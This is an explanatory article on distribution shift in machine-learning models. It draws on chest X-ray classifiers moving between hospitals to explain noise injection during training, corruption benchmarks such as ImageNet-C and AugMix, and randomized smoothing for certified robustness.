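# Noise Injection, Diverse Training Data, Calibration and Out-of-Distribution Detection as Ways to Assure AI Performance

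## What distribution shift is and what assurance asks for

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it receives in use. It happens in ordinary situations, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner, when patients in one city are older than those in another, or when a wildlife camera films a different background in a new forest. Models often make more errors after such a change, and the wrong answers can look just like the right ones.

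Researchers have developed two groups of methods in response. Noise injection (adding random disturbances to inputs or to a network's internal values) and diverse training data are meant to keep the model performing well under distribution shift. Calibration (matching a model's stated confidence to how often it is right) and out-of-distribution detection (spotting inputs that come from a different source than the training data) are meant to show when people should not rely on the output. People use both groups for assurance, meaning a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that a system will perform as required in stated conditions.

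### Why a test score covers only data like the test data

Suppose hospital A builds a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, for chest X-rays. Its developers train the model on images that radiologists have labelled "healthy" or "pneumonia", adjusting the numbers inside it until its answers agree with the labels. They leave some patients, perhaps a fifth, out of training and then count how often the model is right about them. A good score on these patients rules out mere memorising. But their images came from the same machines as the training images, and the same radiologists labelled them, so the score only estimates how the model will do on more patients from hospital A.

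Suppose hospital A X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a mobile machine and everyone else standing up in the radiology department. Pneumonia shows in 80 of 100 bedside images and 10 of 100 department images. A model could ignore the lungs, label every bedside image "pneumonia" and every department image "healthy", and be right on 80 + 90 = 170 of 200 images, or 85%. It would also score about 85% on test patients from hospital A, because they were X-rayed under the same routine as the training patients. If the model were then used at hospital B, where every patient is X-rayed with a mobile machine and 20% have pneumonia, it would label every image "pneumonia" and be right on 20%.

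The bedside view is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Models in practice combine such clues with real signs of disease, so their performance rarely falls that far. Still, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) notes that X-ray models often do worse at another hospital, partly because they have learned shortcuts specific to one site or one way of taking the image.

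O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* that applying a test score to a new setting assumes the new data vary in the same ways as the test data, and that no test set is large enough to ensure this in an open-ended task. They cite a network for identifying animals that was trained on more than 3 million automatic-camera images from 18 studies across the United States. It was about 97% accurate on data like its training data, but as low as about 36% on other collections from the same region. The 36% figure is a poor guide to how much accuracy a current model would typically lose, because it comes from a 2020 study and is the lowest result. It does show that a model trained on data from 18 sources can still be much less accurate on new data.

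### The kinds of shift

P(X, Y) is the frequency of each combination of an image X and a correct label Y. Distribution shift between hospitals A and B means that P_A(X, Y) ≠ P_B(X, Y). DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software toolkit for checking data, classifies shifts by which part of this joint frequency has changed.

In covariate shift the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not:

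P_A(X) ≠ P_B(X), while P_A(Y | X) = P_B(Y | X)

Hospital B's scanner might produce paler images. A radiologist would make the same diagnosis from them, but the model was trained on few or no images that pale, so its behaviour on them is unknown.

Semantic shift, by contrast, occurs when inputs belong to none of the classes the model was trained to recognize. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the model has no hope of labeling such inputs correctly. For example, if a patient at hospital B has a collapsed lung, a model that can only answer "healthy" or "pneumonia" will be wrong. Better accuracy on those two classes would not help this patient, but a warning that the case fits neither would.

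DataEval's guide adds two cases. Label shift means the classes become more or less common. In the X-ray collections that Chapagai and colleagues compared, edema (fluid in the lungs) appeared in about 2% of the test images from the training hospital and about 17% of those from Stanford. Concept drift means the right answer for the same image changes, for instance because hospital B's radiologists apply a stricter definition of pneumonia.

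A move between hospitals usually mixes several of these shifts. The training hospital in that study was the clinical center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 38% of test images were front-to-back views, the kind that bedside machines usually take. At Stanford, 84% of the images with a recorded view were front-to-back, and the two Hanoi hospitals in the study supplied none. Among patients whose age was recorded, the median was 48 at the NIH and 62 at Stanford. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, while panels of radiologists agreed on the labels for the other sites. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a paper on an X-ray competition, compares results on a Spanish and an American collection and warns against attributing the gap to the hospital alone, since the two sets also differed in disease mix, view, resolution and brightness.

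### What recent moves did to real models

Many of these studies report AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case (a patient with the disease) higher than a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Chapagai and colleagues trained two common types of image network on the NIH data and tested them, unchanged, on data from Stanford and Hanoi. The average AUROC of the first network, a DenseNet-121, fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford on the eight findings that both sites label. In Hanoi, on a different set of ten shared findings, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, which they think is consistent with the cleaner labels there. On these figures alone, the model seems to perform well at other sites.

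But to flag a patient, the model needs a threshold as well as a ranking. The threshold is the score above which it reports the finding, and the researchers had set these thresholds on NIH images. At Stanford, the network's sensitivity for edema, the share of true cases it flags, fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, or one patient out of 121. Its sensitivity for enlarged hearts fell from 40.9% to 13.6%. The second network, a vision transformer, flagged none of the edema cases, although its sensitivity for collapsed lung tissue rose from 49.5% to 70.0%.

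After a distribution shift, a model can still rank patients perfectly but miss every case. Suppose three patients with edema score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 at hospital A, three without it score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. The ranking is perfect, and the model catches all three cases. If hospital B's paler images halve every score, the patients with edema score 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35 and the others score 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. AUROC is still 1, but the model misses all three cases because every score is below the threshold.

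Other 2026 results fit this account. In *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), developers in Thailand tested a chest X-ray system on 5,992 cases from 13 other hospitals. Mean AUROC fell only from 0.994 to 0.970, but mean sensitivity at the old threshold was 82%. For collapsed lung tissue, sensitivity was 67%, though AUROC was 0.983. A model can also raise more false alarms instead of missing more cases. In the 2026 study *NeuroPlast*, a pneumonia model trained on children's X-rays from Guangzhou fell from 97.9% accuracy to 79.5% on a database from Qatar and Bangladesh. It still caught 99.4% of the pneumonia cases but cleared only 59.4% of the healthy people. In the same study, a skin-cancer model trained in Vienna caught 45.2% of melanomas there and 18.6% in Barcelona.

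In some studies, the model's ability to rank patients by risk also gets worse. In *An Adaptive Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, several X-ray models had internal AUROCs above 0.84, but the best combination of them reached 0.650 on Stanford's collection. A DenseNet-121 in that study scored 0.632, while Chapagai and colleagues measured 0.824 for a network of the same design on images from the same hospital. For fluid around the lungs, the DenseNet-121 scored 0.442, which is worse than guessing. A score below chance suggests that part of the problem lies in the labels, and the paper notes that the collections followed different labelling protocols. Whatever the cause, one model's published drop is weak evidence of how much another model will lose at the same hospital.

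The effect also occurs outside image data. In *Early individualized risk prediction using clinical data for children*, researchers trained models on the records of Vietnamese children with dengue and tested them on Thai children. AUROC was 11% lower on average for predicting dengue shock, the dangerous late stage of the disease, and 17% lower for a broader set of outcomes. They also measured the shift by training a separate model to tell which data set a record came from. It scored 0.84, where 0.5 would mean that the two groups of patients looked alike.

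### Three meanings of "worst case"

A system can perform well on average and still fail badly in some cases, so people who depend on it ask about its worst case. They may mean quite different things by "worst case."

One meaning is the worst small change to an input. Fix an image x and a limit ε on how much anyone may alter it, and ask whether any alteration δ within that limit changes the answer:

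does f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε?

Here f is the model and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. Attackers deliberately search for such changes, and researchers call the results adversarial examples. High accuracy does not show that a model can withstand them. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray cite work on skin-lesion and brain images in which a model's initial accuracy did not predict its robustness to these attacks.

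Another meaning is the worst subgroup, the one with the highest error rate when patients are divided by, for example, age or type of scanner. (Worst-group accuracy, the usual measure, has its own section.) *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026), a summary of the research, reports that a model for spotting high-risk pregnancies had an AUROC of 0.964 on internal tests and 0.865 on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria. Among the third of women with the highest blood glucose, the AUROC was 0.581, not far above guessing, and the model wrongly flagged two thirds of the women in that group who were not at high risk. The subgroup is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.581 runs from 0.430 to 0.732, so the weakness could be milder than it looks, or the model could be useless for these women.

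People may also mean the error rate in the worst new environment, out of all the hospitals, countries or forests where someone might use the model. The 36% for the animal-identification network is this kind of figure, but only for the places tested.

These differ in what can be established. A limit ε fully defines the permitted changes, and for some methods it is possible to prove that no change within the limit alters the answer. Subgroups form a finite list, so a hospital can measure performance on each one that it has thought to name and has enough labelled cases for. No complete list of future environments exists, so a hospital cannot test them all.

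A method that helps with one worst case may do nothing for the others. Training on images with added pixel noise can make a model's answers steadier under small changes, and it might help if hospital B's scanner is grainy. But it gives no reason to expect better results for women with high blood glucose, or for a hospital where every patient lies in bed. Collecting more records from the weak subgroup addresses that weakness at the hospitals that supplied the records, but not necessarily elsewhere. When a developer calls a model robust, it is useful to ask which changes, patients or places the developer tested.

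### What assurance asks for

Assurance begins with a requirement that specifies a level of performance, a population and a set of conditions. Hospital B, for example, might require the classifier to find at least 90% of edema cases among adults X-rayed on its current scanners. An average AUROC of 0.824 is not enough to show this, because the evidence has to address all three parts of the requirement. The networks that Chapagai and colleagues tested at Stanford would have failed such a requirement almost completely, even though their ranking scores looked respectable.

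O'Shea-Wheller and Murray conclude that, for now, only testing on data from the deployment itself truly evaluates a model for that deployment, and Chapagai and colleagues advise hospitals to re-tune thresholds on a local sample before use. Both recommendations are sound, but local testing has limits. It needs local labels, which radiologists must take time to provide, and a sample of a few hundred images may hold only a handful of cases of a rare disease. The results also go out of date. If hospital B replaces its scanner next spring, they no longer describe the system in use. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray's own university, Exeter, warns in *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren't as smart as we think* that people often fail to notice a model's failure until it has done extensive damage.

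The two groups of methods help in different ways. Suppose the classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 images. A method that prevents errors, such as better training data, might reduce them to 60. A method that flags errors leaves the model unchanged, but might send 200 doubtful images, containing 70 of the errors, to a radiologist. That leaves 30 errors among the 800 images the model handles alone, and the radiologist has 200 extra images to read. Under semantic shift only flagging can help, since the model has no right answer to give.

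Flagging can work on single images or on whole batches. DataEval's guide recommends doing both, because a batch can look normal overall even if it contains a few very strange images.

Flags can also be wrong. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, the model's own confidence separated its correct findings from its false ones with an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.69, and heatmaps showing which part of the X-ray had driven the answer barely improved on that. Flagging methods can themselves fail under distribution shift. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) describes a detector for computer-generated chest X-rays, with a threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of genuine NIH images. On 957 genuine X-rays from another collection, it wrongly flagged 568 (59%). A second version, built on a medical image model, wrongly flagged 16%. The detector failed for much the same reason as the edema threshold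 at Stanford, because its developers had tuned it on images from one place.

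## Adding noise to the training data

Developers usually inject noise during training. At hospital A, they could take each labelled X-ray, add a small random number to each pixel, and train the model to give the same diagnosis for the grainy copy as for the original.

The experiments below use four main kinds of noise. Gaussian noise adds a number drawn from a bell curve to every pixel. Impulse noise, also called salt-and-pepper noise, turns randomly chosen pixels fully black or fully white. Speckle noise resembles Gaussian noise but grows with the pixel's brightness. Poisson noise, or shot noise, imitates the uneven arrival of light or X-rays at a detector.

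Noise injection changes the inputs but not their labels. Label noise, which a later section covers, is an error in the labels, such as a pneumonia image marked "healthy". Noise injection is one form of data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies that keep their labels. Other forms, such as flipping, cropping and rotating, move or remove parts of an image, whereas noise alters pixel values and leaves everything in place. Developers can also add noise at prediction time, which makes it possible to prove that an answer is stable (the subject of the next section), and noise inside a network can improve its confidence estimates.

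### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

In linear regression, the effect of noise has an exact formula. Such a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it predicts how ill a patient is from two measurements, w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the correct score is y. Training looks for weights that make the squared error (w·x − y)² small. Now add random noise ε to the measurements, with an average of zero and a variance of s² on each one. The squared error becomes

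(w·x + w·ε − y)² = (w·x − y)² + 2(w·x − y)(w·ε) + (w·ε)²

Over many draws of the noise, the middle term averages zero because ε does. The last term averages s²(w₁² + w₂²), provided the noise on one measurement is independent of the noise on the other. So

average error with noise = error without noise + s²‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the squared length of the weight vector. If s = 0.5 and the weights are (3, 1), the noise adds 0.25 × (9 + 1) = 2.5. Training on noisy copies is therefore the same as training on clean data with a charge for large weights, a standard technique called ridge regression. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) describes this match as well known, and as exact for linear regression.

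The penalty matters most when several sets of weights fit the data equally well. If x₁ and x₂ always have the same value in the training data, the weights (4, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 2) all give the same predictions. With s = 0.5, their penalties are 4, 2.5 and 2, so training with noise leads to (2, 2). That model is steadier, because an error of 1 in x₁ shifts its prediction by 2, compared with 4 for the weights (4, 0).

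Neural networks have no exact formula, but Bishop derived an approximate one in 1995, as *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) recounts. Let L(x) be the loss, the quantity that training reduces, for an image x. For small noise, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

L(x + ε) ≈ L(x) + ε·∇L + ½ εᵀHε

Here ∇L, the gradient, is the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel changes, and H, the Hessian, describes how the loss curves. With Gaussian noise the gradient term averages zero, which leaves

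average L(x + ε) ≈ L(x) + (s²/2) × (sum of the curvatures along each pixel)

Suppose an image has a single pixel, and its value changes by u. If the loss is 0.1 + 4u², its curvature is 8, and noise with standard deviation s = 0.5 adds 0.125 × 8 = 1 to the average loss. If the loss is 0.1 + 0.4u², the same noise adds only 0.1. Training with noise therefore favours networks whose loss stays flat around each training image. *Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) shows that when a network already fits its training data and the loss is squared error, the curvature term becomes a penalty on the squared gradient of the network's output with respect to its input. In a linear model that gradient is w, so the penalty is again the ridge penalty.

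Impulse noise behaves differently because it changes the average image. Suppose each pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), has a 10% chance of turning black or white with equal odds. A pixel at 0.9 then averages 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, a shift towards grey. For a probability p the average shift is p(½ − x), so the gradient term no longer cancels:

average loss ≈ L(x) + p(½ − x)·∇L + a curvature term

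In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) derive this formula and interpret the extra term as a penalty on the gradient that is strongest for very dark and very bright pixels. This interpretation is loose because the term can be negative. Strictly, the term favours a network whose loss does not rise as the image fades towards grey. The expansion also assumes small disturbances, but Wiemann and colleagues replaced up to 65% of the pixels, so it can only be a rough guide to their results.

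These formulas describe the effect of small random changes to the training images. Jacobsen and colleagues observe that real data tend to lie near a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs, and that random noise almost always moves a point off that surface. Random grain will practically never turn an X-ray from hospital A into one that hospital B's paler scanner would produce. The formulas therefore give much more reason to expect steadier answers on grainy images than on paler ones. Jacobsen and colleagues also tried noise that follows the surface. Models trained with it generalised better than those trained with ordinary noise when the surface was strongly curved, but the tests used simple three-dimensional shapes, such as a rolled-up sheet.

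### How researchers score performance on damaged images

The usual test of robustness to image corruption is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 kinds of damage to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. These are three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic distortion, which stretches or squeezes small regions). Each kind has five levels of severity, which makes 75 damaged versions of the validation set. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C do the same for tiny images in 10 and 100 categories.

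To score a model on one kind of damage, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

corruption error = (model's five error rates, added) / (AlexNet's five error rates, added)

A model with error rates of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% has a sum of 200. If AlexNet's sum on the same images is 300, the model's corruption error is 67%. The mean corruption error (mCE) averages this figure over all 15 kinds of damage. ResNet-50, a standard image network, scored 76.7% against AlexNet's 100%, but it also makes far fewer errors on undamaged images (23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich found that the extra errors caused by damage had hardly changed between the two generations of networks.

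The mCE is an average over corruptions that were not chosen to make the model fail, so a good score does not establish performance in any of the three worst cases described earlier. Hendrycks and Dietterich also discourage training on the 15 test corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how models perform on corruptions absent from their training. Gaussian and impulse noise are both among the 15, so a developer who trains with them is partly training on the test.

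### AugMix, and what noise adds to it

AugMix is the augmentation method that noise injection most often has to beat. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, make each altered copy in three steps:

1. Run the image through three separate chains, each of one to three randomly chosen operations, such as a small rotation or a reduction in the number of colour levels.
2. Blend the three results with random weights.
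3. Blend that mixture with the original image, again with a random weight.

If a pixel is 0.6 in the original image and 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 after the three chains, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a mixture of 0.56, and blending this equally with the original gives 0.58. Blending in the original keeps the image recognisable even when one chain distorts it badly. AugMix also adds a consistency loss, which penalises the network when its predicted probabilities differ between the original and two altered copies.

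Hendrycks and colleagues left out of AugMix every operation that overlaps with the benchmark, including all noise and blur. For one common network, average error on CIFAR-100-C still fell from 53.3% to 43.6% with random chains of operations alone, to 39.8% when the chains were blended, and to 35.9% when the consistency loss was added. On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered the mCE of ResNet-50 from 80.6% to 68.4%, and error on undamaged photographs also fell slightly.

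Wiemann and colleagues test whether noise injection still helps. They insert one noisy epoch (a full pass through the training data) after every five clean ones. They do this because constant noise stops a network from learning fine detail, while a single noisy phase loses its benefit if it comes early in training and reduces accuracy if it comes late. Switching to noisy images can make the gradient jump, so they also rescale each noisy gradient to 0.4 times the typical gradient length in the last clean epoch. If the typical clean gradient has length 2 and a noisy one has length 10, they multiply the noisy one by 0.08 to give it a length of 0.8.

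Wiemann and colleagues trained each network from five random starting points. The table gives the average error rates, in percent, on CIFAR-100 images. They call these averages mCE, but they do not divide by AlexNet's errors.

| Training method | Undamaged images | All 15 kinds of damage | The 12 kinds other than noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.7 | 52.6 | 47.1 |
| Standard + Gaussian noise | 24.9 | 47.5 | 43.2 |
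| Standard + impulse noise | 24.8 | 49.3 | 43.8 |
| AugMix | 25.2 | 36.9 | 34.6 |
| AugMix + Gaussian noise | 24.9 | 35.3 | 33.9 |
| AugMix + impulse noise | 24.3 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Training with Gaussian noise cuts a standard network's average error on corrupted images by 5.1 points. AugMix cuts it by three times as much, and adding noise to AugMix cuts it by only another 1.6 points. Much of the benefit of noise is on corruptions that resemble it. The averages imply that Gaussian training cut error by about 10 points on the three noise corruptions and 4 points on the rest, or by about 5 points and 0.7 points when added to AugMix. The improvement on uncorrupted images is less than a point, not much more than the reported uncertainty.

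The noise schedule and the rescaling matter a good deal. When Wiemann and colleagues added Gaussian noise in every epoch, error on undamaged images rose from 25.7% to 43.4%, and error on the 12 other kinds of damage rose from 47.1% to 51.9%. Alternating noisy and clean epochs gave the lowest average error on damaged images, 42.3%, but raised error on undamaged ones to 28.3%. Alternating without the rescaling gave 43.1% on damaged images and 27.6% on undamaged ones. A developer therefore has to decide how much accuracy on undamaged images to give up for better performance on damaged ones.

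They also fine-tuned larger networks on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-R, a set of renditions, such as drawings and sculptures, of 200 ImageNet categories. Gaussian noise lowered the error of ResNet-50 from 63.2% to 62.4%, and impulse noise lowered it to 61.8%. For a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, Gaussian noise lowered the error from 55.9% to 53.8%, and impulse noise lowered it to 54.7%. AugMix alone lowered the error to 55.3% for ResNet-50 and 48.6% for the vision transformer, and adding noise improved these results by less than a percentage point.

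On ImageNet-C the improvements were similar, at one to three points, but the starting figures are odd. The standard ResNet-50 misclassified 79% of the images with altered brightness. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports about 30% for a ResNet-50 with similar accuracy on undamaged photographs. The fine-tuning or testing probably differed, so the CIFAR-100 results are more reliable evidence.

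Other augmentations have since achieved lower error than AugMix with noise. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, trained on computer-generated images repainted in the style of other pictures and reached 74.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100-C, an error of about 25%. The networks differ, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 35.3% above, but the gap is large.

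### Damage that does not resemble the noise

Noise injection works best when the test images carry the same noise as the training images. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) added Gaussian noise, impulse noise or blur to a share of the CIFAR-10 training images, then tested on a fully corrupted test set. Altering only 5% of the training images sharply reduced the loss, and altering more than 10% brought little further gain. A hospital that knows exactly how grainy its new scanner's images are could add matching noise to a small share of its training images.

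Training with noise can reduce accuracy on images with other kinds of damage. In 2019, Yin and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise. Accuracy on images with shot noise rose from 68% to 92%, but it fell from 90% to 72% on foggy images and from 82% to 57% on images with altered contrast. They offered an early explanation based on frequency. High-frequency changes, such as grain, vary from one pixel to the next, while low-frequency changes, such as fog, vary slowly across the whole picture. They proposed that the network had learned to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog and contrast changes disturb.

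Average accuracy in that experiment rose from 77% to 83%, but the mCE, measured here against the network trained without noise, fell only from 100 to 98. This is because the mCE averages the ratios of new to old errors for each kind of damage. Errors on shot noise fell to about a quarter of their former level, while errors on fog nearly tripled. The average of these two ratios, 0.24 and 2.8, is 1.52, which counts as a deterioration even though the total number of errors on the two kinds of damage fell. A hospital that needs its classifier to work in one particular condition should look at the figure for that condition, since neither summary score shows the losses on fog.

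The frequency explanation failed when Yin and colleagues tested it by training on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. Accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggested that natural images carry most of their information in low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore fine grain but cannot easily learn to ignore broad haze.

Later results suggest that the harm depends partly on how much of the training uses noise. When Wiemann and colleagues added Gaussian noise in only one epoch out of six, the vision transformer's error fell slightly, from 70.7% to 67.3% on fog and from 62.9% to 59.9% on elastic distortion. When they added noise in every epoch, their network got worse on corruptions other than noise, much as Yin and colleagues' network did.

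Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tried to match the noise to the kind of image damage, such as blur. They used a small network that classifies images of clothing and added noise to its internal values instead of to the images. They first recorded how these values changed between clean and altered versions of the same images. They then added noise with the same pattern, so that values that shifted together under blur also received noise together, and retrained the later layers on clean images.

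On images with strong motion blur, the network was right 30% of the time without noise, 29% with unshaped noise, and 64% with noise shaped by motion blur. On images with Gaussian noise, the figures were 59%, 62% and 82%. Shaped noise did not help with elastic distortion, where the network scored 79% without noise and 77% with shaped noise.

The benefits mostly did not transfer between kinds of damage. Noise shaped by rotation gave little or no help with motion blur. Benefits did transfer between Gaussian and impulse noise, and to some extent between snow and brightness, presumably because they alter images in similar ways. These results come from a small network and simple images, and the method requires examples of the damage in advance, but the findings are consistent with the CIFAR-100 figures. Noise helps with damage that affects the network in a similar way, so a developer who doesn't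 know what kinds of damage hospital B's images will have cannot rely on it.

### A move between hospitals

Mai and Hall (2025), in *Noise Injection*, tested the method on an actual change of hospital. They trained a neural network to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia on chest X-rays, using only 509 images, all from one medical network in Spain. At each pass they randomly applied Gaussian, speckle, Poisson or salt-and-pepper noise. They tested the network on 97 images from the same Spanish source and 849 from Arkansas, Germany, the NIH and Stanford, and averaged the results over 31 random starting points.

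With noise, AUROC on the outside images rose from 0.827 to 0.879 and accuracy from 71% to 79%, while AUROC on the Spanish images fell from 0.886 to 0.858. Mai and Hall emphasise that the AUROC gap between the two settings shrank from 0.060 to 0.021, but this was partly because the model got worse on the Spanish images. The gap in specificity, in this case the share of COVID-19 cases that the network recognised as such, widened from 4.6 to 11.2 points. Specificity rose from 82.5% to 83.7% on the outside images and fell from 77.8% to 72.5% on the Spanish images. For a hospital abroad, the 5-point rise in AUROC on the outside images is the more useful finding.

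Adding noise helped little in three further experiments, where Mai and Hall took the COVID-19 images and the pneumonia images from unrelated hospital networks, so a model could get the right answer by recognising the hospital. With German COVID-19 images and Spanish pneumonia images, AUROC without noise was a suspiciously high 0.999 on images from the training sources but 0.721 on outside images. Noise raised the outside AUROC only to 0.768, and the share of outside COVID-19 cases the network recognised fell from 27% to 19%. When the pneumonia images came from the NIH instead, the network recognised 12% of outside COVID-19 cases with or without noise. Noise raised the outside AUROC by three to five points in all three experiments, but the networks apparently kept using the shortcut.

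The linear model shows why noise cannot be expected to remove a shortcut. Let x₁ be a shadow on the lung and x₂ the bedside view, and suppose that in hospital A's data both are 1 for every patient with pneumonia and 0 for everyone else. The correct score is 4 for pneumonia and 0 for healthy. The weights (4, 0) use only the lung, and (2, 2) use both clues equally. Both fit the training data perfectly, but noise with s = 0.5 adds a penalty of 4 to the first model and 2 to the second, so training with noise favors (2, 2). At hospital B, every patient has a bedside X-ray, so x₂ is always 1. There, the model that uses only the lung gives a healthy patient a score of 0, while the model from noisy training gives 2, halfway to pneumonia. The same noise would have improved a model that started with weights (0, 4), which use only the bedside view. The penalty depends only on the size of the weights,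 not on whether a clue is a sign of disease or of the hospital.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found a similar dependence on the data for a stronger kind of perturbation. They trained a classifier on artificial data with one reliable feature and one spurious feature, changed each training example slightly in the direction that hurt the classifier most, and trained a second classifier on the result. When the spurious correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to learn, the second classifier relied on that feature more than the first had. When the reliable feature was easier to learn, the second classifier relied more on that one. With a weaker correlation, perturbations that changed every input value by the same small amount reduced reliance on the spurious feature in a wide range of cases. Random noise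 does not target a model's weak points, so the result applies to noise injection only by analogy.

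## Adding noise at prediction time to certify an answer

An adversarial perturbation is the small, deliberate change that turns an input into an adversarial example. Attackers usually find one by following the gradient, as training does, but towards a wrong answer. Random grain on an X-ray from hospital A would rarely change a model's answer from "pneumonia" to "healthy", but a chosen pattern of the same size often can.

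Developers can measure resistance to such changes by attacking their own model and counting the answers that survive. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that a good score shows only that a particular attack failed, and that stronger attacks later broke many defences. Certified robustness replaces the score with a proof that no change up to a stated size, called the certified radius, alters the model's answer for a given input. In 2019, methods that analysed a network exactly could handle at most about 100,000 internal values. Their method, randomized smoothing, avoids this limit because it only needs to run the network.

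### From noisy copies to a radius

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. For an image x, g returns the class that f chooses most often on copies of x with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation s. Nobody can compute those frequencies exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and note the most common class, A.
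2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A. Fresh copies keep the choice of A from biasing the count.
3. Use the count to calculate pA, a lower bound on the true share of votes for A, with 99.9% confidence. No other class can have a share above pB = 1 − pA.
4. If pA is above one half, return A with the radius below. Otherwise, abstain.

R = (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, that has a share p of the area under the curve to its left. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. When pB = 1 − pA, the formula simplifies to R = sΦ⁻¹(pA).

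Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, s is 0.5, pA is at least 0.9 and pB is at most 0.1. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. R is a length, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change of length 0.64 spread evenly alters each one by 0.64/√150,528 = 0.0017, less than half a grey level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. With the same length, an attacker could instead change a single value by 163 levels, or 100 values by 16 levels each.

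The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. With s = 0.5, a typical noisy copy is at a distance of about 194 from the original, roughly 300 times the certified radius.

### Why the proof works

The noisy copies form a cloud of points around x. If an attacker moves x by δ, the cloud moves by δ. A small move can change f's answer at x, but the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote shares cannot change much.

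To find out how much they can change, Cohen and colleagues ask which classifier would lose the most votes. It must give A at least 90% of the votes in the original cloud, but it can place the other 10% anywhere. The most damaging place is the edge of the cloud that lies in the direction of δ, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, A's share after the move is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/s)

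where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve to the left of z. With pA = 0.9 and s = 0.5, a move of 0.3 leaves A with Φ(1.28 − 0.6), or 75% of the votes. At 0.64 the share falls to 50% and A loses its majority. Any other classifier with 90% of the original votes does at least as well, so the radius holds for every f.

The bound is also tight. The classifier with the flat boundary changes its answer just beyond R, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone. A real network is rarely this worst case, and its answer may stay the same well beyond R.

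The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 vote for A, the true share could be slightly below 1. With 99.9% confidence it is at least 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8s, or 1.9 when s = 0.5. A radius of 5s would require about 24 million copies, all voting for A.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. They tested 500 images, so the higher figures have a margin of error of about four points. Their table lists the 19% under s = 0.5, but the certified radius at that noise level can't exceed 1.9, so the figure presumably belongs to a model with more noise.

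Larger radii need more noise, which hides more of the picture and lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs. The model that scored 49% classified 67% of these photographs correctly, and the model that scored 12% classified 44% correctly. An ordinary ResNet-50, the same type of network, is right about 76% of the time.

Most later progress has come from making f better at recognising noisy images, and training it on noise is close to essential. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard smoothing at s = 0.5 certified 45.4% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 with a noise-trained network, compared with 0.2% without noise training.

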